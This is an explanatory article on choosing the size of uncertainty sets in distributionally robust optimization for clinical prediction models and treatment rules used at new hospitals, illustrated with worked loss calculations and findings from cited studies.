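# Choosing the size of an uncertainty set for clinical models used in new hospitals: what must be assumed about future patients

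## Why a model meets different patients in a new hospital, and what an uncertainty set does about it

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's recorded features, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, to estimate an outcome such as death in hospital or the onset of sepsis. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients. Hospitals that contributed none of those records then use it on their own patients, who may be older, sicker or treated differently. One family of statistical methods addresses this by building the model to perform tolerably well on every patient population in an *uncertainty set*, a collection of populations surrounding the original one. Choosing the size of this set requires an assumption about how much patients at new hospitals may differ from the original patients, before anyone has seen their data.

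A model's performance varies between hospitals, sometimes by a lot. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). For an early version of its sepsis model, the records-software company Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues then tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations and got 0.63. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites this contrast to argue for validation in each setting. The updated version does better, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* still found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites. Such gaps can have several causes, the simplest of which is a difference in the patients.

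### The same kinds of patient in different proportions

Suppose that 80% of the patients in the training data are younger and 20% are older. The model's average loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, is 0.10 for younger patients and 0.30 for older ones, so its overall average is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. In a new hospital where 60% of patients are older, the overall average becomes 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22. The loss rises by more than half because a larger share of patients are older, even though the average loss within each age group is unchanged.

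P is the *training population*, the patients whose data went into building the model, and Q is the patient population of a *target hospital*, one that will use the model but supplied no training data. The move from P to Q in this example is a *subpopulation shift*, meaning that both populations contain the same kinds of patient but in different proportions. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove the rule behind this arithmetic. With two groups, the change in average loss equals the change in one group's share times the gap between the groups' losses, here 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With more groups, the change is at most the total share that shifts between groups times the gap between the highest and lowest group losses. The average loss can also fall, as it would to 0.11 at a hospital where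 only 5% of patients are older.

So a new mix of patients does harm only where the model already serves some patients worse than others, as models usually do. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, built a model of in-hospital death from a cohort of 212,140 patients. Its AUROC was 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 45 and 0.73 for those aged 75 to 90. Such gaps may come partly from medicine and partly from training, because errors in a rare group barely change the average that training minimises. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, where the majority groups supplied 90% of the training data, accuracy was about 31% in the worst-served group, against a mean of about 66% across groups.

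Hospitals see different mixes of patients for ordinary reasons. *Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching* (2025) treats each hospital's electronic records as a convenience sample of the wider population, shaped by location and administrative habits. Research datasets are also shaped by their selection criteria. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) describe a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The patients scanned had to be smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia, so in an ordinary hospital the winning model could have mistaken another disease for cancer.

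The *density ratio*, w = dQ/dP, is how many times more common a kind of patient is in the target hospital than in training. For older patients in the example w is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and for younger ones it is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Its average over the training population is always 1, so giving some patients more weight means giving others less. Multiplying each training patient's loss by w and averaging the results gives the target hospital's loss, which is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.30 = 0.22. Anyone who knew w could calculate this without any outcomes from the new hospital. But as Dockès and colleagues point out, no reweighting of a dataset that contains only men will produce one with women in it.

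The calculation also assumed that older patients in the new hospital fare the same as older patients with the same records did in training. When only the distribution of features changes, and outcomes given those features stay the same, the change is a *covariate shift*. When outcomes or treatment effects differ between the hospitals for patients with identical records, the change is a *conditional shift*, and weights computed from the features cannot correct for it.

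Which of these changes occurs in a new hospital depends partly on what the records include. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates a tumour's volume from a CT image. If the study discarded noisy images, the relation between image and volume stays the same in the wider population. But if patients who received little contrast agent were less likely to enter the study, and the model does not take the dose as an input, the same image corresponds to a different volume in the wider population than in the study. Similarly, if nobody had recorded age in the earlier example, a change in the share of older patients would look like a change in outcomes in the records.

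A single performance figure from a new hospital combines these things. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) grouped patients in a Dutch heart registry by how closely they resembled the patients used to develop a model that predicts death after valve implantation. In several settings the overall result looked poor, yet the model did as well for some subgroups as it had where it was developed. In others the overall result was acceptable, but the model failed in clinically relevant ways for some subgroups.

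### Choosing a model for the worst case

Nobody knows w for a hospital not yet seen. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) therefore replaces the one unknown Q with a whole set of candidates. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, give the general form, which in the present notation reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta; X, Y)\right]$$

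Here θ stands for the model's parameters, X for a patient's features, Y for the outcome, ℓ for the loss, and 𝒰 for the uncertainty set around the training data. The inner step takes one model and finds its highest average loss anywhere in 𝒰, called its *worst-case loss*. The outer step picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss. If 𝒰 contains only the training data, this is the same as ordinary training.

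To see how much hangs on the reach of 𝒰, call the model from the worked case A and give it two invented rivals.

| Model | Loss, younger | Loss, older | Average at 20% older | Average at 60% older | Average at 100% older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.168 | 0.184 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With the same training data, the best choice among A, B and C depends on which patient mixes 𝒰 contains. If 𝒰 contains only the training mix, A is best. If it contains every mix with up to 60% older patients, B is best, with a worst case of 0.184. If it extends to a hospital with no younger patients, C is best. The best choice changes from A to B once the set extends beyond 37.5% older patients, and from B to C beyond 75%.

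Without the minimisation, the inner step computes a fixed model's worst-case loss, which can serve as a stress test of a finished product. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, designed such a test for a reviewer who cannot alter the model and has one evaluation dataset. The reviewer specifies what may change, such as how often doctors order a certain blood test, and what must stay fixed, such as the patient population. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, also evaluate a given model "instead of robust training". They show how to run the test in reverse, by setting the highest tolerable loss and finding how far the population can shift before the model exceeds it. With a ceiling of 0.20, Model A passes until half the patients are older. Their method also searches combinations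 of features that nobody thought to list. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they found that errors varied considerably across groups defined by age and race together, which checking age and race separately can miss.

An overlarge uncertainty set does less harm in a stress test, where it produces an alarming number that people can argue about, than in training, where it changes the model. Every hospital that installs the model then gets the changed predictions, including hospitals whose patients look just like the training population.

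The same method applies to a *treatment rule* (an "individualized treatment rule" in the literature), which assigns a treatment to each patient from recorded features, except that the goal is now to maximise a benefit instead of minimising a loss. In *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (Mo, Qi and Liu, 2020), each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(+1) and Y(−1), one under each of two treatments, and larger is better. Y(d) is the outcome under the treatment that rule d picks. The rule's *value*, V(d) = E[Y(d)], is the expected outcome if every patient follows the rule. A randomised trial can estimate this value, even though each participant got only one treatment, by keeping the participants whose assigned treatment agrees with the rule and weighting each outcome by one over the probability of that assignment. A robust rule maximises the lowest value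 across the patient distributions in the uncertainty set.

Mo and colleagues note that a covariate shift does no harm if the treatment rule may be any function of the features. The best such rule gives each patient whichever treatment works better for patients with that record, so it remains best in every hospital where treatment effects are the same. But decision makers often want a simple rule, which will give some patients the worse treatment, and the patient mix determines which of these mistakes do the least harm overall. In a simulated example with linear rules, where value was measured as the gain over assigning treatments by coin toss, the ordinary rule fell 94% short of the best linear rule after the patients' features shifted, while a robust rule fell 9% short. In exchange, the robust rule gave up 37% in the training population.

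### Sampling error is a different problem from a different hospital

There are two reasons to put an uncertainty set around the training data, and they call for different set sizes as data accumulate. The first is sampling error. The training records are a finite sample from P, and a model can fit chance patterns in that sample. If 20% of 1,000 training patients are older, the true share in P probably lies within about 2.5 percentage points of 20%. With 100,000 patients, the margin falls to about 0.25 points. A set meant to cover this error can therefore shrink as the sample grows. For one broad class of sets defined through density ratios, Blanchet and colleagues suggest a radius proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training patients.

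The other reason is that the target hospital differs from P itself. The hospital with 60% older patients differs from the training mix by 40 points whether the developer has a thousand records or a hundred thousand. More records from the same source don't show who attends elsewhere, so a set meant to cover that hospital cannot shrink as the developer collects them.

Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, measure a closely related effect for a continuous outcome whose average level varies between hospitals. They divide the squared prediction error in a new hospital into three parts: error in estimating the coefficients that all hospitals share, variation between hospitals, and remaining variation among patients. Only the estimation error falls with more training data. In one group of their simulations, the other two parts sum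 to 5, which sets a floor on the expected error. Increasing the number of training patients from 50 to 1,000 within the same ten hospitals reduced the error of their mixed model, which allows for differences between hospitals, from 5.82 to 5.45. Spreading 1,000 patients over fifty hospitals gave an error of 5.05. In that model, the outcome for given features varies between hospitals, which makes it a conditional shift, but the floor exists for the same reason. Adding hospitals differs from adding patients within the same hospitals because it at least shows how much hospitals differ.

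The distinction matters to an auditor because much of the theory concerns sampling error. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, which makes DRO more useful against overfitting than against a large shift. A set size taken from such a theorem may therefore be correct without being evidence that the set contains the target hospital's patient distribution.

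### Too small and too large

An uncertainty set that is too small excludes the target hospital. A developer who allowed for up to 30% older patients would have chosen model A, which has a loss of 0.22 at the hospital with 60% older patients, compared with 0.184 for B. A set that is too large worsens performance to protect against populations that will never occur. A developer who allowed for a hospital with only older patients would have chosen C, which has a loss of 0.19 where patients resemble the training population, compared with 0.14 for A. Li, Mao and colleagues derive an upper bound on the excess loss in the target population that shows the same trade-off, though they measure the distance between populations differently. As the set grows towards the target, one term in the bound falls while another, the loss added by caution, rises.

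Simulations also show this trade-off. In *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), the rarer of two groups made up 5% of training patients and 20% of test patients. At some robustness settings, robust methods ranked survival times more accurately in the worse-served group but less accurately overall.

Even if the set covers the target hospital, the robust rule may not improve results there, because it is designed for the worst member of the set and the actual hospital may be a milder one. Mo and colleagues tested their robust rule on populations that all lay inside a single set. Measured by how far each rule fell short of the best linear rule, the robust rule ranged from 37 percentage points worse than the ordinary rule to 85 points better. Blanchet and colleagues call the choice of set under such shifts "not purely a statistical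 problem", since it depends partly on how much risk the decision maker will bear.

How a practitioner can account for differences between patients depends on what data are available from the new hospital. There may be none, because nobody yet knows which hospital will use the model. The hospital may provide only summary demographics, such as the age bands of last year's admissions. It may share individual patients' features without outcomes, which helps on the assumption that the distribution of outcomes given features has not changed. Or it may share features with treatments and outcomes, usually for a small number of patients. Individual records used to choose the set size, with or without outcomes, form a *calibration sample*.

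## Deciding which differences between hospitals to guard against

The size of an uncertainty set is often stated as a *minimum share*, α. The set contains every population made up of at least a fraction α of the training patients. The number has no meaning until someone decides what may differ between hospitals. If model A's losses are read as error rates, it misclassifies 10% of younger patients, 30% of older patients (a fifth of the training population) and 14% of patients overall. Suppose α is 20%. If only the age mix may change, the worst population consists entirely of older patients and has an error rate of 30%. If outcomes may change along with age, the worst population contains all the misclassified patients (14% of the training population) and enough correctly classified ones to reach 20%, so its error rate is 14/20, or 70%.

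Both calculations use the same model, data and α. They differ in whether they assume that older patients at the new hospital fare like older patients in training. That is a clinical question, which the developer cannot answer from the training records alone. So the developer has to choose the kind of set before its size. The developer also has to choose the loss before the size, because a population with many wrong predictions may still be easy to make decisions for.

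### Named groups, or any group the records can describe

The easiest set to explain to a clinician is a mixture of named groups. If P₁ to Pₘ are the patient distributions of m groups, such as age bands, the set is

$$\mathcal{U} = \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \right\}$$

where q_g is the share of group g in the target hospital. The average loss in any mixture is the average of the group losses, weighted by these shares, so it is highest when the group with the highest loss has a share of 1. The worst case is therefore the loss of the single worst group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses this set to train neural networks, a method known as group DRO. Among the three models compared earlier, it would always choose C, whose loss in its worst group is 0.19.

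Group DRO in this form has no separate size parameter, so the list of groups determines how far the uncertainty set extends. The set always includes a hospital where every patient belongs to the group on which the model performs worst. A developer who considers that unrealistic can cap each group's share of patients, but then has to justify the caps. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* defines its groups using prior knowledge of spurious correlations, which are associations that hold in the training data but may fail elsewhere. To define groups of patients, a clinical developer would need to know which kinds of patient the model serves badly and which of those are more common at some hospitals than at others.

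A long list of groups can't safely replace this knowledge, because each group needs data. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, bounds how far a learned treatment rule falls short of the best one when the proportions of k predefined subgroups may change. One term of the bound is proportional to √(k log k / n), where n is the sample size, ignoring logarithmic factors in n. Going from 4 groups to 40 makes that term about five times larger unless the sample grows too. Neural networks can also reach a low loss on the training patients of every group and still do badly on new patients from the small groups, unless the developer regularises them strongly.

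Mixing groups changes their proportions but not the distribution of patients within each group. If the older patients at the new hospital are frailer than those in training, the set does not cover that difference. The groups can also be whole hospitals, as in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), which treats each environment that supplied data as a group. The set then includes each hospital's own outcomes and habits of care, so it covers some conditional shifts, but only those that a mixture of the known hospitals would produce. The paper also treats each group's own distribution as uncertain.

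A developer who cannot name the groups can instead guard against any subpopulation that is defined by the recorded features and makes up at least a fraction α of the training patients. To find the model's loss on the worst such subpopulation, the developer estimates each patient's expected loss from the features, then averages the loss over the fraction α of patients with the highest estimates.

Clinical judgement is now needed to choose the features, because the method assumes that outcomes given those features stay the same. When the training data come from a trial, Mo and colleagues show that this requires two conditions. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being in the trial and some chance of being in the target population. Among patients with the same features, whether someone entered the trial must also be unrelated to how they would fare under either treatment. A good trial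 design can secure both conditions. When the training data are one hospital's routine records, nobody planned which patients would be included, and the second condition is a guess about everything the records leave out.

The worst subpopulation may also not resemble the patients of any real hospital. When Subbaswamy and colleagues searched for the 60% of patients on whom a real diagnostic model performed worst, letting all features vary, the age distribution of that group was quite different from the original. This is a reasonable test for a reviewer who is worried about age, but it is little help to one who wants to know how the model would perform if the same patients went to a hospital whose doctors order different tests.

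### Changing one clinical practice and holding the patients fixed

To isolate a change of that kind, Subbaswamy and colleagues sort the variables into three sets. The *immutable* variables Z keep their distribution. The *mutable* variables W may change, given Z. The remaining variables V respond to the other two as they did before. The data distribution then factors as

$$P(Z)\;P(W \mid Z)\;P(V \mid W, Z)$$

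and the analyst replaces only the middle factor. In practice this means looking for the worst fraction of patients separately at each value of Z, so that every value of Z remains as common as it was. If W contains all the features and Z is empty, the method reduces to the search over all feature-defined subpopulations.

They applied it to models for diagnosing sepsis, built from 278,947 emergency department encounters, 2.1% of which involved sepsis. W was whether a clinician ordered a certain laboratory test, and Z was the patient's demographics and whether the patient had sepsis. As the permitted share shrank, accuracy fell, and the link between having sepsis and getting the test weakened. They concluded that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely than in those that test selectively. They later checked the estimates at a second hospital, which ordered the test more often.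 Another model, trained to be stable when test ordering changes, did better in its worst cases than the first model did in its own, significantly so at shares of 10% or less.

This experiment measured performance by accuracy, which is a weak measure for a rare disease. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9% of these patients, and for the same percentage in every shifted population, because Z includes disease status. Subbaswamy and colleagues also report that the ordinary model was more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside warning score, at every share they tried. A hospital cannot tell from that comparison which of the two misses fewer cases of sepsis.

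Choosing Z requires knowing why doctors order the test. Z has to include the reasons that also affect the outcome, or the shift will involve more than a change in testing policy. For example, if doctors test patients who look ill and nobody records how ill they look, a population with more tests also has sicker patients. Nobody can tell from emergency department records how a model performs in intensive care, where different events occur.

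A hospital's testing policy can change how likely disease is among patients with the same record. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a simulated example in which half the patients have a disease. Doctors order a test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The model uses the test result, if there is one, and whether a doctor ordered the test, because the order itself is a sign of disease. Before anyone looks at the result, a tested patient has a 73% chance of being sick. In a hospital that tested everyone, the chance would be 50%. An uncertainty set restricted to covariate shift does not include this change, because covariate shift means that patients with the same record have the same chance of disease in every hospital.

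Suppose the reviewer keeps the disease rate fixed and sets the share at 20%, which sounds moderate. The set then contains a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, and that hospital is the worst case. It is in the set because 27% of healthy patients had the test and 27% of sick patients did not, so a fifth of each group can consist entirely of such patients. The same worst case occurs at any share below 27%.

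Thams and colleagues propose describing the change by a formula instead. They shift the log-odds of ordering the test, where the odds are the probability of a test divided by the probability of no test. One parameter, δ₀, moves the log-odds for all patients, and a second, δ₁, adds a further change for sick patients only. Limits on δ₀ and δ₁ then define the set. They tighten the limits in steps, with these worst cases:

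| Permitted change in testing | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| Any change to either rate | 100% | 0% | 16% |
| Any δ₀, with δ₁ between −1 and 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05, with δ₁ = 0 | 11% | 49% | 69% |

The limit on δ₀ in the last row corresponds to a fall in the overall testing rate from 50% to 30%. Parametric sets are attractive mainly because they give a laboratory manager a claim like this to dispute, which a minimum share of 20% does not.

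The steps represent a conversation with clinical experts, who look at each worst case together with its loss and rule out what they find unrealistic. But each step adds an assumption, and these assumptions account for the entire rise from 16% to 69%, since neither the model nor the data changed. An expert who sees the 16% accuracy next to the testing rates has a motive to call the scenario unrealistic. It would be safer to show experts the testing rates first and the accuracy only after the limits are settled. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss will be too optimistic if the specified shifts leave out an important real change.

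The choice of model can also depend on the limits. In a version of the example where age affects the risk of disease, Thams and colleagues compare a model that uses only age with one that also uses test orders and results. Changes in testing policy don't affect the age-only model, so a developer who feared arbitrary changes would choose it. Yet the full model has the lower loss unless testing falls a great deal. Its worst-case loss is also lower when δ is the same for all patients and lies between −1.5 and 1.5. To choose between the models, a developer therefore needs some idea of how much testing may change.

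### Sets that let features and outcomes move together

A developer who doubts that outcomes given the features will stay the same could use a *joint* set, which lets everything vary at once. The 70% error rate at the start of this section came from such a set. Once α is at or below a model's error rate, the worst population in a joint set consists only of patients the model got wrong, so the model's accuracy on them is zero. Thams and colleagues point out that a classifier with 80% accuracy has zero worst-case accuracy for every α up to 20%. At those sizes, the stress test gives the same result for a model whose errors would be concentrated in a real hospital as for one whose errors are scattered at random.

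A milder version of the problem affects treatment rules. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, study rules under a conditional shift with no change in the features' distribution ("concept drift" is their term). They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the target population, which is zero when the two populations are the same. It splits into two parts:

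$$D(Q_{X,Y}\,\|\,P_{X,Y}) = D(Q_X\,\|\,P_X) + D(Q_{Y \mid X}\,\|\,P_{Y \mid X})$$

The first part measures the change in features, and the second measures the change in outcomes given features. A joint set of size δ limits only their total, so it includes populations in which a change in patient mix accounts for part or all of δ. If the mix is known to be the same, those populations cannot occur, and a rule that protects against them loses performance without any benefit.

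Wang and colleagues tested how much unnecessary caution lowers outcomes by comparing their method with one designed for joint sets, in simulations with three possible treatments. With 19,500 training records and δ = 0.05, their rule had a worst-case value of 0.231 and the joint method's rule 0.066. This comparison favours their rule because the worst case is over the same conditional set that it was built for. They also drew 100 random test populations at a distance of 0.1 and recorded each rule's lowest average outcome among them. These values were much closer, at 0.217 for their rule and 0.202 for the joint method's. The joint method was needlessly cautious in both tests, but the second suggests that the resulting loss can be modest in populations someone might actually meet.

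They treat the two parts differently because a target population's features are often available, while its outcomes are not. An analyst who has the features can correct for a change in patient mix by reweighting, and keep the worst-case protection for a change in outcomes among patients with the same features. Without records from the hospital, the patient mix is also unknown, and letting both parts vary is no longer a mistake. Separate limits would still be easier to defend than one limit on the total, since a clinician can have reasons for expecting older patients that are unrelated to whether a drug works less well. A set that lets only the features vary has the opposite fault, because its worst case is too mild if patients with the same features have different outcomes at the new hospital.

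### When a change in patient mix cannot harm a treatment rule

A short formula shows why covariate shift does no harm when the rule may be any function of the features. Let C(x) be the average benefit of treatment +1 over treatment −1 for patients with features x, and let d(x), which is +1 or −1, be the rule's choice. In a target population with density ratio w, the average advantage of the chosen treatment over the other one is

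$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[w(X)\,C(X)\,d(X)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P\left[w(X)\,|C(X)|\right]$$

The two sides are equal when d(x) always has the same sign as C(x), so that every patient gets the treatment that is better for patients with the same record. The density ratio is never negative, so it changes how much each patient counts but not which treatment is better. A developer who is free to choose this rule can therefore ignore the size of a set of covariate shifts.

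The size of the uncertainty set matters again when the treatment rule is restricted. Suppose that, compared with no treatment, a drug changes an outcome score by −1 in younger patients, +2 in middle-aged ones and −1 in older ones. The best unrestricted rule treats only the middle-aged, but a hospital wants a simpler protocol that treats everyone above some age. If the three groups make up 40%, 40% and 20% of patients, the best such protocol starts at middle age, for an average gain of 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.6. In a hospital where the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, the same protocol gives 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.2, and it would be better to treat nobody. The unrestricted rule remains best in both hospitals, with gains of 0.8 and 0.4. With an age cutoff, the choice between treating from middle age and treating nobody depends on whether the uncertainty set includes hospitals with more than twice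 as many older patients as middle-aged ones.

The linear rules in the simulation by Mo and colleagues fail for the same reason. The true boundary between patients who should get one treatment and those who should get the other is curved, so any straight line puts some patients on the wrong side. The ordinary rule makes its mistakes where the training population had few patients, but the target population had many patients there, and the treatment mattered more to them.

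The result also holds under some changes beyond covariate shift. Outcomes may be worse at the new hospital under both treatments, as long as the difference between the treatments is unchanged for each kind of patient. That difference may change too, but only if the same treatment remains better for each kind of patient. For a restricted rule, Mo and colleagues show that such a change acts as an additional weight. If one kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital and also benefits twice as much, it gets four times its original weight, and a set size chosen from patient numbers alone would be too small.

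It also concerns the true benefit C(x), which nobody knows. A developer has only an estimate, which is least reliable for kinds of patient that were rare in training but may be common in the next hospital. So allowing a very flexible rule removes one reason to worry about the patient mix, but errors in the estimate are still a reason to worry.

### Losses that reflect the hospital's decision

The argument about flexible rules assumes that the hospital can give every patient the better treatment. A hospital with ten intensive care beds and fifteen candidates can't, and whether one patient gets a bed depends on who else has arrived. Ren, Byun and Wilder argue in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) that in such settings a stress test based on individual accuracy identifies the wrong populations.

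They explain this with an emergency department that has a treatment in short supply and two types of patient. Outcomes for the first type are hard to predict, but these patients almost never need the treatment. Outcomes for the second type are easier to predict, but their need for the treatment varies widely. The shift that most damages accuracy fills the department with the first type. The model then makes many errors, but they hardly matter because few patients need the treatment and nearly any allocation is a good one. A department full of the second type is harder to run, even though the model is more accurate there, because staff have to choose among patients with real and differing needs.

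Ren and colleagues use a *decision loss*, which compares the allocation based on the model's predictions with the one the decision maker would have chosen knowing the true outcomes. In the version they call top-k, the aim is to give k units of a resource to as many people as possible who truly need them. This loss is defined for a whole group of people, such as one day's patients in an emergency department, and is not a sum over individuals, so their uncertainty set has two levels. The mix of groups may change, and so may the mix of people within each group, as when an outbreak brings in many respiratory patients at once. The user has to choose a size for each level.

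Ren and colleagues ran their experiments on US census data, not clinical records. They predicted whether a person was employed, the person's income in dollars, and whether that income was above $50,000. The imagined decision maker wanted to direct a limited programme to people who were unemployed or poor. They grouped people by US state. For each of several losses, they searched for the worst shift and then measured all the other losses under it.

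The most worrying result is for models trained in the ordinary way to classify incomes as above or below $50,000. Under the shift that was worst for accuracy, their top-k loss was on average only 14% of what it was under the shift that was worst for top-k. A reviewer who tested only accuracy would have underestimated the possible harm to the allocation by a factor of about seven. This figure is for one task and one pair of losses, and the data don't show how large the gap would be for beds or transplants. But the emergency department example shows how the same kind of gap could arise in a hospital, wherever the patients who are hardest to predict are not the ones staff must choose among.

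## What a chosen size claims about future patients

A developer first decides what may differ between hospitals, and the set size then limits how much it may differ. Researchers express this size in several ways, and each can be restated as a claim about patients that a clinician could dispute. For example, a minimum share of one third means that no kind of patient will be more than three times as common at the new hospital as in the training data. A doctor at a regional kidney centre might know that kidney patients there exceed this limit.

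### The minimum share

A target population Q belongs to the set with minimum share α if there is some other population Q′ for which

$$P = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha)\,Q'$$

Q′ consists of the training patients who remain after Q is removed. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) use this definition in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* to train models for subpopulations not identified in advance.

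The definition is equivalent to capping the density ratio w = dQ/dP at 1/α. Q′ cannot contain a negative share of any kind of patient, so αQ can never exceed P, and w is at most 1/α. Conversely, if w never exceeds 1/α, subtracting αQ from P leaves a share of zero or more for every kind of patient, and dividing the remainder by 1 − α gives a valid Q′.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 training patients are younger and 200 are older. The largest group in which 60% of patients are older contains all 200 older patients and 133 younger ones. This group is a third of the data, which matches the density ratio of 3 (60% divided by 20%) for older patients at a hospital with the same age mix as the group. The remaining 667 patients are all younger.

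The cap applies to every kind of patient that the chosen features can describe. A hospital with the same age mix as the training data still falls outside the set with α = 1/3 if it runs a dialysis unit and has ten times the proportion of patients with kidney failure. Describing patients in more detail can raise the highest density ratio but never lower it, because a group's ratio is an average of the ratios of the finer kinds within it. An α justified using age bands alone may therefore be too large once the features include diagnoses. The set places no lower limit on the ratio, so any kind of patient may be missing from the target hospital.

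The worst-case loss, an average over the fraction α of training patients with the highest expected loss, has a name in finance, the *conditional value at risk*. If μ(X) is the expected loss for patients with features X, a standard result gives

$$\sup_{Q:\,w\le 1/\alpha}\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu(X)] \;=\; \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big]\right\}$$

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The formula replaces a search over all possible populations with a search over one number, η. The best η is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α from everyone else.

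Model A has a loss of 0.10 for younger patients and 0.30 for older ones, who make up 20% of the training population. At α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.10 and older patients exceed it by 0.20, so the worst-case loss is 0.10 + (0.2 × 0.20)/0.5 = 0.18. Averaging the losses over the worst half of the population gives the same figure. That half consists of all the older patients (20% of the population) and enough younger ones to add another 30%, so 40% of its patients are older. A developer who chooses α = 0.5 is therefore claiming that the share of older patients will at most double.

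Li and colleagues, who stress-tested the warfarin dosing models, suggest choosing α from the smallest group that a model should serve well. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, they set α to 5%, the share of the smallest such group in the warfarin data. The resulting set contains far more than these groups, because they allowed all the recorded features, including genetic markers and medical history, to define a subpopulation. They found that the loss in the worst 5% of patients was as much as six times the average. This is a fair warning about some patients, but a whole clinic would have that loss only if all its patients came from that 5%, and choosing α this way provides no evidence that such a clinic exists.

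### The robustness constant

A minimum share depends only on the kind of patient whose numbers grow the most. Mo and colleagues limit an average of the density ratio instead. Their set contains every population for which

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_P\left[w^k\right]\right)^{1/k}\le c \qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad \mathbb{E}_P\left[w^k\right]\le c^k$$

The left-hand side is the L^k norm of the density ratio, and c is the *robustness constant*. When c = 1, the set contains only the training population, because w averages 1 and any variation in it raises the norm above 1. The power k can be any number above 1, and a higher k gives more weight to kinds of patient that become much more common. As k goes to infinity, the norm becomes the largest value of w, and the set becomes the one with a minimum share of 1/c.

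Mo and colleagues mostly use k = 2, which makes the limit easy to interpret. Each kind of patient is w times as common at the target hospital as in training, so E_P[w²] equals the average of w over the target hospital's own patients. This average can be at most c². At the hospital with 60% older patients, w is 3 for those patients and 0.5 for the other 40%, so the average is 2. This hospital is in the set if c is at least √2, or about 1.41.

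Because w averages 1, subtracting 1 from both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[(w-1)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_P\left[w^2\right]-1\;\le\; c^2-1$$

The left-hand side here is the *chi-square divergence*, another common measure of the distance between populations.

Suppose a hospital treats only one kind of patient, whose share of the training population is a. The density ratio is 1/a for that group and 0 for everyone else, so E_P[w²] = a × (1/a²) = 1/a. The hospital is in the set whenever a is at least 1/c². Mo and colleagues used c = 20 in the illustration where their robust rule did much better than the ordinary one after a shift. That set includes hospitals whose patients all belong to a group that makes up only 1 in 400 of the training population. Their simulated training data had 10,000 patients, so 25 of them could represent a hospital's entire population.

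When k is infinite, c = 20 means that some patients could be twenty times as common. A clinician might reasonably read it the same way when k is finite, but that would be wrong. In general, the smallest admissible group has a share of c^(−k/(k−1)), which changes greatly with k. Mo and colleagues tried the five values of k below.

| Power k, with c = 20 | Smallest group that could be the whole hospital | Largest shift in the mean of normally distributed features |
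|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 in 3,200,000 | 4.90 standard deviations |
| 1.5 | 1 in 8,000 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 1 in 89 | 1.73 |
| Infinite | 1 in 20 | 0 |

They report that their results were not very sensitive to k. But in those simulations they chose c using a sample of target patients, so its value could differ for each k. A developer who fixes c in advance can't adjust it for k in this way.

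The last column of the table comes from a formula that Mo and colleagues give for features with a bell-shaped distribution. If the features are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, then a hospital where only the means have changed, to a vector μ, is in the set when

$$\|\mu\|^2\le\frac{2\log c}{k-1}$$

For c = 20 and k = 2, the limit is 5.99, so the means may move by up to 2.45 standard deviations in total. The preprint gives this limit as 4 log 5, or 6.44, which does not match its own formula. A later simulation in the preprint uses a grid of means that runs up to 2.448, the square root of 5.99.

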